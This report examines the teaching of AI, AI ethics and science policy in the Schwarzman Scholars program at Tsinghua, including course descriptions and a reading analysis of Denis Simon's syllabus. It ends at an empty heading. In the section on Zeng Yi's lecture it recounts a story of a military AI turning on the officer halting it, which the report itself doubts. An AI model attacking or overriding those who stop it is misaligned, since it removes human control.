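# Artificial intelligence and technology policy in the Schwarzman Scholars master's program at Tsinghua University

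## The program, its degree and the public record of its teaching

Schwarzman Scholars is a one-year, fully funded master's program in global affairs at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It takes about 140 students a year, who live and study together in Schwarzman College on the Tsinghua campus. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a modest part of the teaching. It is one of three topics for closer study in a core course, according to Schwarzman College's *Governing Emerging Global Challenges* (2025). There is also a course on AI ethics, and AI comes up in parts of the guest program. Most of what an outsider can learn about this teaching comes from short course summaries and the program's publicity, which describe topics and aims better than they describe what happens in the classroom.

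### Founding, admission and the year in Beijing

The program is named after Stephen A. Schwarzman, chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, who initiated it. Schwarzman College's Chinese-language overview, *清华大学苏世民书院概况*, dates the start of the project to April 2013 and the College's formal opening as an institution to October 2015. Tsinghua academics developed the first curriculum with colleagues from Harvard, Oxford, Stanford and several other foreign universities. The dean is Xue Lan, who also holds posts in AI governance.

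Schwarzman Scholars' *Global Leadership for the 21st Century*, a brochure from about 2016, reports that 3,054 people applied for the first class and 111 got places, half of them from the United States and Canada. By Schwarzman College's count, 110 Scholars from 30 countries started in August 2016, and they graduated in July 2017. The College then admitted 126 people to the second class and planned for 140 in the third. The early brochure gives a figure of up to 200 a year, but the program has not come close to that. A recent brochure, Schwarzman Scholars' *The world is changing. Be ready to lead it*, reports more than 4,000 applicants for a little over 140 places. About 40% of each class comes from the United States, 20% from China and 40% from elsewhere.

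Applicants must be between 18 and 28, hold an undergraduate degree and be highly proficient in English. In its early recruiting, Schwarzman College accepted graduates of any subject, and Schwarzman Scholars' *Standard Schwarzman Scholar Messaging*, a text for the 2026 admissions round, still mentions backgrounds in business, politics and healthcare as well as technology. Instructors teaching AI at the College therefore can't assume that their students know how to program.

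The year starts in August with orientation. Scholars take much of the core curriculum together in the fall and spend a week in November doing fieldwork outside Beijing. During the first teaching module they also study a language, which is Chinese for most international students, with advanced English as an alternative. In 2016 the College described the program as eleven months of intensive study. The next class to be recruited begins in August 2027.

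### What happened to the concentrations

Older and newer accounts of the degree differ. The Schwarzman Scholars brochure from about 2016 describes a master's in global affairs with three concentrations: international studies, public policy, and economics and business. All students took five core courses, on Chinese culture and history, the global economy, leadership, comparative government and international relations, and then chose courses within one concentration. Science and technology were part of the public policy concentration, along with the environment, public health, education and urban planning.

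Schwarzman Scholars no longer requires students to specialize. Its current material lists no concentrations, and the program states on its curriculum page that students need not focus their electives in any one area. Many electives still come from the three old fields. The core curriculum covers leadership, China and global affairs. All Scholars receive the same Master's Degree in Global Affairs, which already had that English name in 2016.

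No available source dates the change. In a recruiting notice for talks in late December 2016, the College still told applicants to choose one of the three fields. The first securely dated account without the concentrations is Schwarzman Scholars' *A Curriculum for the 21st Century* (2022), an article from July of that year. Schwarzman Scholars' *Global Leadership for the 21st Century*, an undated brochure with the same title as the first, falls between the two. It has the three pillars in place of the concentrations and puts the class size at more than 140. The College had planned to reach 140 only with the third class, which arrived in August 2018, so the brochure is probably no older than the selection of that class.

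Pages by outsiders show that the program once had three concentrations, but very little about when they ended. University fellowship offices tend to copy a program's wording and leave it up for years, so their pages could easily mislead. Public University Honors' *Schwarzman Scholars*, an American account of the class of 2019, lists all three concentrations, as does Barnard College's *Schwarzman Scholars*, which was still online in late 2025. Kalamazoo College's *Schwarzman Scholars Program* (2022) goes further and describes a degree in one of the three fields.

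The reason for dropping the concentrations is just as uncertain. In the 2022 article, Joan Kaufman, then senior director for academic programs, said the curriculum had changed substantially over six years to keep up with the world and to "more closely focus on the core mission of the program". Dropping the concentrations would fit that description, but Kaufman was talking about the curriculum as a whole and did not mention them.

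The change does matter for technology. In 2016 the program advertised science and technology policy as part of one of its three tracks. The undated brochure lists it among the subjects open to everyone, and by 2022 the program was naming AI and climate change as emerging issues covered by its electives. The 2025 core course then introduced AI to Scholars who had not sought it out. This history covers only what the program advertised, and a lecturer in 2016 may well have discussed AI without any brochure mentioning it.

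The Chinese name of the degree is harder to establish than the English one, "Master's Degree in Global Affairs". Tsinghua University's *清华大学有权授予的专业学位名称* (2024), the official list of professional degrees that the university may award, includes two candidates but does not match degrees to colleges. One is 全球领导力 (Global Leadership), a master's degree with the code S1259, which the university marks as outside the national catalogue of degrees. The other is 国际事务 (International Affairs), with the code 0355, which looks closer to the English title. Global Leadership is more likely because the College's Chinese notices describe the program as developing 全球领导力, but this is an inference from wording. The English title may not be a translation of the Chinese name.

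### What a Scholar has to do now

The core curriculum has a course on global affairs, a course on China and a cluster of leadership courses. The China course covers political, economic and social change since 1978, according to Schwarzman College's *Institutional and Social Transformation in Contemporary China* (2025). Scholars must take four leadership credits, at most two of them from "Leadership in Practice", a series of one-credit courses taught by practitioners. At least two credits therefore come from the longer courses, and Schwarzman College's list of these includes courses on business, public organizations, diplomacy and security, and public crises.

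Electives fill much of the rest. Scholars can take courses on China and other subjects at the College, or courses in Tsinghua's other English-taught master's programs, including those in law, public health, public policy, environmental studies and business. This limits what can be said about the program's teaching on AI, because two Scholars in the same class may study very different amounts of AI beyond the core, and the College's own course list does not include what they take elsewhere on campus.

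Every Scholar also completes a capstone, alone or in a group. Schwarzman Scholars' *Program Experience* lists the accepted forms as a case study, a policy analysis, an industry analysis or a field research report, and a group may work on a question set by a client. Schwarzman Scholars' ten-year retrospective compares the capstone to a master's thesis. Internships are optional. Earlier Scholars instead had a Practical Training Project, in which small groups did consulting-style work for companies and nonprofits.

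The Deep Dive is a graded, two-credit course that takes Scholars out of Beijing for a one-week field trip. They attend lectures and go on excursions around the capital both before and after the trip. There are several types of trip. On business development trips, Scholars visit companies, state-owned enterprises, incubators and government agencies to learn what drives innovation and growth. Past destinations include Shenzhen for high technology, Hangzhou for e-commerce and Suzhou for pharmaceuticals. On state-led development trips, they study how local governments handle issues such as schooling, aging and poverty. On rural trips, they may stay with a local family for the week.

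Depending on the destination, the Deep Dive can be a lesson in technology policy or have almost nothing to do with it. A Scholar in Shenzhen might see how officials and firms deal with each other in a technology hub. In the retrospective, one member of the class of 2025 describes a trip to Jingdezhen that was about art, culture and the city's revival, and another recalls supply chains and a textile manufacturer around Guilin. Past destinations show that the program has offered contact with China's technology industry, but not that a given class met anyone who builds or regulates AI.

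### How fast the courses change

The program's 2022 article has the only public figures on course turnover. The College offered around 40 courses a year, five or six of them new, and about 80% of the curriculum stayed the same from one year to the next. That means about eight courses changed each year, two or three more than the number of new ones. The difference may be revised courses or rounding. At five or six new courses a year, a list could gain fifteen or more within three years, so a course description is decent evidence for the year around its date but quickly becomes weaker evidence for later years.

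The number of courses on the College's website is consistent with the 2022 scale. The site lists 15 entries under the College's "other electives", nine under its China-related courses, eight leadership core courses and seven in the practice series. These total 39, excluding the courses in global affairs, ethics and the China core. The College may not have taught some of the listed courses in a given year.

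The same website carries a complication that affects AI directly. Its course pages bear dates in January 2025 or in late August and early September 2025, and the headings above them differ:

| Part of the catalogue | Heading | Dates on its entries (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Core: China | 中国发展 (China's development) | January |
| Core: leadership | 领导力核心课 (leadership core courses) | January |
| Core: leadership | 领导力实践系列 (leadership in practice series) | January and August |
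| Core: global affairs | 全球治理历史 (history of global governance) | September |
| Core: global affairs | 全球治理与挑战 (global governance and challenges) | September |
| Electives | 中国相关课程 (China-related courses) | January and August |
| Electives | 其他选修课 (other electives) | January and August |
| Electives | 行业前沿系列 (industry frontiers series) | January |
| Separate heading | 专业伦理课组 (professional ethics course group) | September |

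Schwarzman College's list of leadership in practice courses has January and August entries side by side, which suggests that the dates record when someone posted each description, rather than marking separate spring and fall catalogues. If so, the dates alone don't show whether a course was new in August or had ended by September.

One course moved out of the electives during 2025. Schwarzman College's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (EGAI)* (2025), posted on 12 January, is in the industry frontiers series of electives, along with a course on digital society. Schwarzman College's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 2 September, has nearly the same description but is in the professional ethics group, which is outside the electives. That group also includes a one-credit course, described in Schwarzman College's *Business Ethics* (2025). Schwarzman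 Scholars' *Professional Ethics*, on the program's separate English-language website, uses the matching heading.

It is unclear whether the move changed anything for students. It seems more likely that the College only reclassified the course, from a subject at the frontier of industry to a branch of professional ethics. The separate heading could mean that every Scholar must now take a course from the ethics group, but the curriculum page lists no such requirement and the retrospective still includes AI ethics among the electives.

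It is similarly unclear whether all Scholars study AI in the core. Two courses share the heading "global governance and challenges". One includes AI among its topics. The other covers international institutions, and its description in Schwarzman College's *Global Governance and Regulation* (2025) does not mention AI. The College's public pages do not specify whether Scholars take both courses or choose between them, in which case some may not study AI in the core.

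### What the documents can prove

Course descriptions are the most plentiful evidence. Each covers aims and topics in a paragraph or two, usually without naming a teacher and never with a reading list or weekly schedule. The descriptions show what the College announced but not how many hours a topic received, and their wording can outlast the course it was written for. The program's English-language site has two undated accounts of the core teaching on global challenges. Schwarzman Scholars' *Core Curriculum* lists six topics, and Schwarzman Scholars' *Global Affairs* lists three. Both include AI, but a reader who found only one would get the rest of the course wrong.

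A syllabus is much better evidence because it sets out sessions, readings and grading, but it is still a plan. Tsinghua University's *MBA Elective Course Syllabuses* (2026), a packet for business students that includes a Schwarzman College course on Chinese law, states that its contents are "only for reference" and that instructors will hand out the final version in class. A syllabus shows which readings a teacher meant to assign, not whether students read or discussed them.

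Event notices show what the College scheduled, and later reports can confirm that a talk took place and include some of what the speaker said. Attendance is seldom recorded. Capstones and Scholars' own accounts give the most direct view of the students, but they come from people who chose their subject or whom the program chose to feature, and a good paper on AI may reflect its author's previous job more than anything taught in Beijing. None of these documents shows what students learned. Showing that would require graded work from a whole class or a comparison of what Scholars knew before and after the year, and the program has published neither.

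## What the course descriptions say about artificial intelligence and cybersecurity

### AI in the global affairs core

A Scholar with no special interest in AI is most likely to study it in the core course on global affairs. In 2024–25 the course was required for every Scholar and carried three of the degree's 28 credits, according to Schwarzman College's *Degree Requirements for Master of Global Affairs* (2024). Two different descriptions of the course are public, and both include AI.

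Schwarzman Scholars describes a two-module course on its English-language website. One module covers China's relations with different regions of the world. The other covers the governance of global challenges, beginning with debates over global leadership and institutions and then moving to six topics. "Artificial intelligence, regulation, and ethics" comes first, followed by climate change and the environment, arms control and non-proliferation, public health, inequality, and migration. The module ends with student-led panels on how the six topics overlap.

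The version of "Governing Emerging Global Challenges" on the College's own website, dated 2 September 2025, covers only three topics: climate change and the environment; AI, ethics and regulation; and outer space. Schwarzman College calls these "frontier realms" of global governance. Students spend the first part of the module on debates in international relations about systemic risk, leadership and the reform of global institutions, with special attention to what China's growing role means for international rules. This version also ends with a student-led debate.

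AI and climate are the only topics in both descriptions. If the College cut six topics to three, it dropped arms control, health, inequality and migration, all long-established fields of international policy, and added outer space. Keeping AI through such a cut suggests that the planners saw it as a lasting part of the course. It doesn't show that AI gained teaching time, because neither description gives hours and the College may also have shortened the module.

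A Scholar who takes nothing else on AI probably gets only a few hours of it in any case. If the two modules split the three credits evenly and the topics fill half of their module, each topic would get an eighth of a credit if there are six topics, or a quarter if there are three. Either share is less than 1% of the degree. This estimate is rough, because AI may also come up in the opening sessions and the final debate.

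All of this assumes that the six-topic list is the older one, but its page has no date. The list looks older because it describes Global Affairs as a single course, as do the 2022 article and the 2024–25 requirements. By September 2025 the College was calling the teaching on global challenges a module in a "Global Affairs cluster". However, the program and the College run separate websites and may update them at different times. If the six-topic list came later, AI remained a topic while the course was widening.

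The word "cluster" also leaves open whether every Scholar in later classes takes this module, as everyone took Global Affairs in 2024–25.

### The course on AI ethics

Scholars can also take "Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence", which covers the history, nature and future of AI from a philosophical and ethical standpoint, as well as how AI is governed in practice. The subjects Schwarzman College lists for the course include surveillance, large AI models, brain-computer interfaces (devices that connect the brain directly to a computer), driverless cars, defense AI, arms control, the metaverse and digital humans (lifelike computer-generated characters).

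These are a lot of subjects for one course. Driverless cars raise questions about who is liable for a crash, while military AI raises the question of whether a machine should ever decide to kill. The January 2025 description lists "Defense AI and Arms Control" as one item, so the arms control part is probably about weapons that use AI, not nuclear treaties in general. The list leaves out bias, a standard topic in AI ethics, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. It does include the metaverse, and interest in that peaked after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, so parts of the list may be several years old. The College presents these subjects as examples, and a teacher could easily add newer ones.

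The description includes the aim of preventing "potential and existential risks, both technically and socially". An existential risk usually means one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The English text doesn't specify whose existence is at stake, but the Chinese text that Schwarzman College posted in January refers to risks to the survival of human society. It puts the word 甚至 ("even") before them, which makes them the extreme end of a range. The course therefore treats catastrophe from AI as a proper subject for a degree in global affairs, though how much time it spends on the subject is unknown.

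The course also aims to help students "realize proper views and approaches" for developing AI. In English, this can sound as if the course teaches an approved doctrine. The Chinese version uses 正确的观念 ("correct ideas"), a stock phrase in Chinese education. In both languages, the College also encourages students to challenge current ideas. The wording alone doesn't show which phrase better describes the course.

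The College requires students to give presentations and take part in discussions, though in the Chinese text it only encourages them to give short talks and join in. Neither version mentions an exam, a paper, or how much each piece of work counts toward the grade.

### Whether Scholars have to take it

The College moved the course from its electives to the professional ethics group in 2025, apparently changing little but the label. The program's English-language website has copies of the course description under both "Elective" and "Professional Ethics", and the two texts are identical.

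The move matters less because Scholars did not have to choose a course from the ethics group in 2024–25. That year's requirements were ten core credits, eight elective credits, two for language, three for the capstone and five for experiential learning, which covered orientation, the Deep Dive and a lecture series on leadership. There was no ethics category, so a Scholar would have taken AI ethics as an elective.

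The evidence is mixed on whether later classes must take an ethics course. The ethics courses seem designed for different careers, as they might be if every student had to take one. Business Ethics and Schwarzman College's *Ethical Thinking in Public Affairs* (2025) have almost the same four aims, but one is for business and the other for public service. Schwarzman College's *Ethics in International Affairs* (2025) would suit a future diplomat, and the AI course would suit someone going into technology. But Schwarzman Scholars' *Curriculum*, the program's overview page, lists no such requirement. It still advertises electives for 2024–25, so it may be older than the ethics courses.

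An ethics requirement is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. If there is one, a Scholar could presumably meet it with a business ethics course and never study AI.

The College doesn't give the number of credits for the AI ethics course either. Schwarzman College lists one credit each for the public affairs course and Business Ethics, so one credit is a reasonable guess for AI ethics, which would make it half the size of the Deep Dive. But the courses in the group may differ in length, since Ethics in International Affairs has no stated credits and an ambitious three-part plan. That plan includes case studies on emerging technologies and a final part on how innovation is changing the ethics of international affairs. Both could cover AI, although the College doesn't mention it.

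### Zeng Yi's likely role

The College doesn't name the teacher of the AI ethics course. The most likely candidate is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. Schwarzman College's *Teaching Faculty* list for 2024–2026 includes Zeng but doesn't match teachers to courses.

Better evidence is the College's course description, which is nearly the same as the one for *Philosophy and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. That course's page, on the website of the brain-inspired AI research project BrainCog, has a message to students signed by Zeng. Both courses cover the history, nature and future of AI, aim to prevent existential and potential risks, and encourage students to "challenge current ideas and establish new efforts and frameworks". The College's January text also has the same stray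 capitals in "History, Nature and Future", which are gone by September. Zeng probably supplied both descriptions, though another teacher could have borrowed the text.

The College's version of the course adds governance to the title and includes the list of applications. The other version belongs to a school of artificial intelligence and is mainly for master's and doctoral students, though students from any department can take it. Many of its students probably know more about how AI works than a typical Scholar does. They have to hold debates, while the College asks for discussions.

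Zeng's message to those students gives some idea of the arguments the College's course might include. Zeng writes that people in AI keep urging each other to run faster without knowing which direction they should run in. Zeng wants students to draw on neuroscience, psychology, evolutionary biology and anthropology, and to connect them through philosophy. Zeng also thinks AI ethics must cover how people should treat intelligent machines, including "future conscious mechanical lives", as well as its usual concern, the rules people set for machines. The College's description doesn't mention what people might owe to machines, but Scholars may well hear about it if Zeng teaches the course.

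Zeng expanded on these views in a lecture on 5 November 2025 at Yenching Academy, a graduate college of Peking University. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025) reports that Zeng began with the problem of defining AI. As a student, Zeng had searched a library and found more than 70 definitions, some of them contradictory. Zeng now separates AI as a science, which tries to simulate intelligence, from the "umbrella" use of the word for many technologies, including big data and robotics. Zeng wants governance to cover the broader category, because rules that cover only the scientific kind would leave most of the technology in use unregulated. A category this wide may be hard to write into law.

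Zeng then compared people to ants. Zeng said that a chatbot asked about ants will explain how people can use them, for example in medicine or animal feed. People have overwhelming power over ants and rarely think about protecting them, and a superintelligent AI might regard people the same way. The analogy is a good reminder that having power over others doesn't make someone care about them, but it gives no reason to expect that such an AI will be built, or that its makers would fail to give it better values than people show toward ants.

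Zeng argued that only the United Nations can represent all countries fairly, while admitting that it is inefficient and short of resources. On global governance, Zeng favored agreement on specific solutions, such as technical standards for privacy, over a single model for everyone.

Asked about imminent threats, Zeng described a military case, said to be true, in which an AI system ordered to eliminate targets at all costs tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. The academy's report gives no source. The story closely resembles one that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and then withdrew, explaining that it was a thought experiment and no such test had taken place. If the example came up in a course, it would be worth asking for its source.

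Zeng is also involved in the institutions under discussion. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists membership of China's national committee on AI governance and of expert groups at the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. Zeng is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Scholars in Zeng's class would therefore learn about AI governance from someone who helps to shape it, and would hear the case for the United Nations from one of its advisers.

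### Cybersecurity and the Tencent chair

The elective "Cybersecurity and Global Affairs" treats cybersecurity as "much more than a technical problem". It examines how social, economic and diplomatic factors combine with technical ones to make systems more or less secure. Schwarzman College's *Cybersecurity and Global Affairs* (2025) lists the global economy, national security, critical infrastructure and the integrity of information as areas that digital technology affects. The course uses lectures, seminars and workshops.

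The description mentions "emerging technologies" but never AI, and the same is true of the copy on the English-language site, Schwarzman Scholars' *Cybersecurity And Global Affairs*. The course by itself is therefore weak evidence that the program teaches AI. The case for counting it as AI teaching depends mostly on who teaches it.

Madeline Carr, professor of global politics and cybersecurity at University College London, probably teaches the course. Carr is on the 2024–2026 faculty list as the College's Tencent Visiting Chair in Technology. Schwarzman College's event notice *What DeepSeek has taught us about the AI development in China* confirms both posts and describes Carr's research on international norms for cyberspace, cybersecurity and international law, and how company boards handle cyber risk. This research closely matches the course content. The College's page also notes that the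 Chinese text relies on Google Translate because there was no Chinese outline. This is slight evidence for Carr, since a visiting professor from London would be likely to supply an outline in English only. None of these sources names Carr as the teacher.

Carr has also studied AI governance directly. UTS's *Professor Global Politics & Cybersecurity at University College London to join HTI* (2023) announced a six-month fellowship at the University of Technology Sydney, during which Carr would compare how the United States, China and Australia govern AI. Carr would examine what each country hopes for and fears from the technology, and how those hopes and fears shape policy. The project's method, the social construction of technology, treats a technology's development as the result of choices by groups of people rather than as dictated by engineering. Carr could easily include such a comparison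 in a course, and Beijing would be a good place to teach it.

Carr's chair is named after Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging app WeChat and develops AI models. Corporate names are normal for visiting chairs at the College, which also has chairs named after Boeing, Disney and Volkswagen. Carr studies technology regulation, and Tencent has an interest in how governments regulate AI, so the chair raises a question about independence. But the faculty lists give only the chairs' titles and contain no evidence that Tencent has any say in the teaching.

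An older Schwarzman College list, also titled *Teaching Faculty*, shows Ronaldo Lemos, a law professor from Rio de Janeiro, as the holder of the chair. A different holder may teach a different subject, so the cybersecurity elective may last only as long as Carr's appointment.

### Readings, enrollment and classroom debate

Schwarzman Scholars mentioned AI electives in 2022, so the College must have taught the subject before the earliest of its dated course pages. The latest of those pages is from September 2025, and the College may have added or dropped AI courses for the class that arrived in August 2026.

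The lack of reading lists is a bigger obstacle than the dates. A course on AI governance that starts with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, would give students a different idea of regulation from one that starts with China's rules on generated content. On existential risk, students might read researchers who expect advanced AI to escape human control, or critics who think such fears draw attention away from present harms. Zeng's lecture suggests which view one teacher would take, but it doesn't show what students would read, since a good teacher also assigns people who disagree.

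The College gives no enrollment figures for the AI ethics course, so it is unclear how many Scholars take it. It could be a specialist seminar taken by 14 Scholars in a class of 140, or one of the main shared experiences of the year, taken by 70.

Course descriptions also cannot show what students argued. Students are asked to present in public in the AI ethics course and to lead a debate at the end of the global affairs module. An American and a Chinese student might disagree there about surveillance or military AI, or find that they agree more than they expected.

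## A full syllabus on China's science and technology policy

Three Schwarzman College courses have public reading lists, in a packet that Tsinghua University prepared for business students choosing spring 2026 electives. One course is on Chinese law, one is on digital society, and the third is "Science and Technology Policy and Innovation in China", a two-credit elective that Denis Simon teaches. Simon's syllabus is the most detailed of the three, with 59 readings and a description of nearly every session. AI appears in it mainly as an example of a technology that China can no longer easily get from abroad.

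The packet is for 2026, but the class dates in Simon's syllabus run from 17 February to 16 April 2025. The law syllabus in the same packet has a 2026 date, so Simon had probably not yet updated the previous year's plan. The newest assigned reading is from 30 July 2024. The 2025 dates also conflict with each other. The midterm is due on 28 March in the grading table, but in the weekly schedule, students receive it on 2 April and return it two days later.

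Simon has studied Chinese innovation and science policy for more than four decades, according to *Denis Simon*, a profile from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank where he is a senior research fellow. He is the College's Bank of America Chair in China and Global Affairs, according to a notice from CISS (2026), a security studies center at Tsinghua. He also takes a side in the debates that the course covers. In *China Science and Technology Relations 2.0*, Simon and Applebaum (2025) argue that anti-China feeling in the United States has led to policies that damage American science, and they warn against losing access to Chinese research.

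### From Mao to the modern research system

The course starts in roughly chronological order. After an overview of China's rise as a technological power, Simon turns to science under Mao Zedong, when planners followed the Soviet Union and set research goals from the top. Students look at how such a poor country built nuclear weapons and satellites, and developed hybrid rice and the malaria drug artemisinin. Simon largely credits the scientists who had come home from the West and the Soviet Union and worked with others trained in China. The next session covers Deng Xiaoping's reforms from the late 1970s, which gave scientists more freedom after the Cultural Revolution. China also began to send students abroad, welcome foreign investment and import technology.

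In the third week, students learn how national strategies turn into research priorities. Simon divides the system into eight kinds of organization:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology, including the national science foundation
- provincial and local science agencies
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- universities
- other ministries with their own research, such as agriculture
- companies
- intermediaries, such as high-tech parks and incubators
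- the defense research system

Companies do more than 70% of China's research and development by Simon's figures, which is puzzling given how inefficient state-owned enterprises often are. One reason is that firms such as Huawei have strong laboratories. Simon also points to small start-ups, many run by people who have returned from abroad, especially in life sciences and AI. Universities account for only 8–9% of research spending, but they have built many of China's links with foreign scientists. A session on talent covers shortages in key fields, the concentration of skilled workers on the east coast, and an aging population.

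After a reading week, the course moves on to foreign technology. Simon traces official thinking from self-reliance under Mao, through opening to the world under Deng, to "indigenous innovation". This is the policy of building China's own ability to develop technology, by improving imported designs as well as inventing new ones. A session on cooperation then presents China as an increasingly equal scientific partner, with 114 agreements between governments.

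The defense session introduces "military-civilian fusion", the effort to link military and civilian research so that the armed forces can draw on laboratories and companies across the country. Simon notes that China learned this partly from the United States. The second session that week is the midterm.

Simon returns to indigenous innovation in week 8, covering the 15-year science plan China issued in 2006 and the later "Made in China 2025" program. The next session covers "technological self-reliance", meaning less dependence on other countries for key technologies, above all semiconductors. The course ends with the question of whether a country with a state-centered political system and a Confucian culture can encourage creativity.

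### Six AI readings out of 59

A count of the readings shows how much of this course is about AI. Each item on the list counts once, including 12 assignments of pages from the required textbooks.

| Part of the course | Readings | Titles that name AI |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction (week 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Mao and Deng (week 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Research organizations and companies (week 3) | 10 | 0 |
| Universities and talent (week 4) | 7 | 1 |
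| Foreign technology and cooperation (week 6) | 8 | 0 |
| Defense research (week 7) | 3 | 1 |
| Indigenous innovation (week 8) | 4 | 0 |
| Self-reliance (week 8) | 7 | 4 |
| China's prospects (week 9) | 11 | 0 |
| **Total** | **59** | **6** |

About 10% of the reading titles mention AI, or 13% without the textbook assignments, and no session title does. The count misses any discussion of AI in readings on other subjects, such as an article on how China's chip industry responded to export controls. It may also overstate AI's importance in class, because Simon marks all four AI readings on self-reliance "Read selectively".

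The reading in the talent session is *One Thousand and One Talents*, an April 2021 essay by Lucas Irwin in Just Security. Irwin warns that China is on track to overtake the United States in AI, partly because it offers foreign scientists high salaries through its "thousand talents" plan. He wants the United States and its allies to pool their research money in a rival scheme. He also blames the first Trump administration's AI export restrictions for discouraging investment, citing as proof that Chinese AI start-ups drew more venture funding than American ones in 2017. That is poor evidence, because the US Commerce Department did not issue its first AI-specific export rule until 2020.

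For the defense session, Simon assigned congressional testimony by Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, which examined what Chinese military researchers had written about using AI to sway opinion on social media. Some hoped to run large networks of automated accounts with distinct personalities, or to tailor messages to individuals. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no direct evidence that the military had adopted generative AI for this purpose, but judged that it could if it wanted to. One obstacle is that a model might produce answers the Communist Party finds unacceptable, and a model trained to avoid them would probably perform worse.

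The four readings on self-reliance are mostly about industry and competition between states. PYMNTS's *China's AI Surge Could Impact the Global Business Landscape, Experts Say*, a trade-press article, is the least substantial. It reports a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents used generative AI, compared with 65% of Americans, and its experts are executives at a logistics company and a purchasing-software firm.

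The other three are more informative, partly because two of them differ on who drives Chinese AI. Asia Society Policy Institute's *Implications of China's AI Strategy*, a summary of three webinars from 2023, presents the strategy as firmly state-led. Triolo and Schaefer (2024), in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, write that private companies lead the vast majority of generative AI development. They differ partly because the webinar speakers covered surveillance, facial recognition and healthcare, where the state is a major customer or holds much of the data, while Triolo and Schaefer concentrate on companies that build language models.

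The fourth reading, CNAS's *Behind China's Plans to Build AI for the World* (2023), is about China's influence abroad. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue that China is building AI with other countries while Western governments negotiate rules for it, and that the United States should do far more to help those countries develop AI.

### AI safety and international rules

None of the six readings is mainly about AI safety, in the sense of preventing accidents or loss of control, or about international AI rules. Triolo and Schaefer discuss these topics at the greatest length, in the final part of their article. They describe the first US–China government dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, where the American side raised misuse of AI and the Chinese side objected to US restrictions. They also cover the international AI safety summits. China signed the 2023 declaration at Bletchley Park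 in Britain but not the ministerial statement in Seoul the next year, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined Western firms in Seoul in promising to publish a safety framework. Triolo and Schaefer conclude that no AI agreement can apply worldwide without China's full participation.

The Asia Society summary briefly describes China's Global AI Governance Initiative as an attempt to reshape global standards with support from developing countries. A Scholar who read both pieces closely would learn the main diplomatic events up to mid-2024, but little about which dangers the rules were supposed to prevent.

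These readings have also aged quickly. Triolo and Schaefer quote Alibaba's co-founder, Joe Tsai, who said in April 2024 that Chinese AI companies were two years behind their American rivals. By July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment judged that China's AI competed at the global frontier and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough had sped up adoption. The contrast Drexel and Kelley drew between building AI and writing rules has weakened too. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a Chinese bid to lead the drafting of international AI rules through a new organization, WAICO, helped by the spread of Chinese AI abroad. The reading list predates these developments, though Simon may well have covered them in class.

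### Export controls and the case for self-reliance

Simon presents self-reliance largely as a response to American pressure, writing in the session description that US restrictions on semiconductors, AI and other fields have "forced China into a corner" and calling AI one of the best examples. The United States imposed the main restrictions on AI chips in October 2022, when it limited exports of the advanced processors that companies use to train large models, and tightened them a year later.

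The course's own material suggests that China's leaders wanted more technological independence years before the US chip controls, since they announced the indigenous innovation plan in 2006 and "Made in China 2025" in 2015. Simon allows for this by writing that the effort became "even more essential" under US pressure. Working out how much the controls added to that effort is a harder problem for students.

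Triolo and Schaefer give students evidence on both sides of whether the export controls were working. Large Chinese companies had stockpiled enough advanced chips for several years, and Huawei's processors were beating the weakened chips Nvidia made for export on some tests. But Huawei's manufacturing partner was struggling to produce enough chips, and by one estimate the price that AI start-ups paid for cloud computing had risen by 50% in about a year. The controls were hurting smaller firms while giving China a reason to build its own hardware, and either effect could prove larger in the long run.

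At least four of the six AI readings discuss export controls, and none of those four argues for them. Irwin thinks the earlier restrictions backfired, the webinar speakers thought chip sanctions had hastened China's move to homegrown technology, and Triolo and Schaefer think the controls make cooperation on AI rules harder. PYMNTS leaves the matter open. A supporter of the controls would answer that delaying China by even a few years is worthwhile if the technology has military uses. Students could use the testimony on propaganda to start making that argument, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga also points out that the Chinese military wouldn't need the best models for propaganda.

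### Whose views students read

The reading list offers a wider range of views on whether China can innovate than on how the United States should respond. In one article, George Magnus argues that a state-run economy can't foster creativity. In another, Ian Clay and Robert Atkinson warn Americans that China is overtaking them. They wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that has long criticized China's trade and industrial policies. Simon also has students choose one of three other ITIF reports, on electric vehicles, biotechnology and robotics.

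None of those choices is an AI report, probably because of timing. ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* came out on 26 August 2024, less than a month after the newest item on the list. It would have fitted well with Simon's account of self-reliance, since ITIF concluded that export controls had been counterproductive and spurred China to develop its own AI industry.

A little over a third of the readings are academic books, chapters or journal articles. Most of the rest come from think tanks, magazines and newspapers, including four articles from the *South China Morning Post* in Hong Kong. Chinese scholars wrote several readings, but only one reading is a Chinese government document, a January 2024 industry ministry plan for "future industries."

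The most obvious omission is the national AI development plan of 2017, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Students would have to look outside the syllabus for Beijing's own explanation of its AI policy. They would learn about the plan from other people's accounts, such as Irwin's, which stresses the plan's call to connect civilian and military research and leaves out its call for AI laws and ethical standards.

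Simon's own work takes up more of the reading list than AI does. He co-wrote one of the required textbooks, *Innovation in China*, according to the encyclopedia entry *Denis Simon*. Students read from it four times, and Simon wrote, co-wrote or co-edited four other items, making eight in all. Leading specialists often assign their own work, but here it gives one view of US–China cooperation an advantage. Paul Triolo also appears often, as author or interviewee in three readings and as a speaker in the webinars summarized in a fourth.

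### Grading and the ban on ChatGPT

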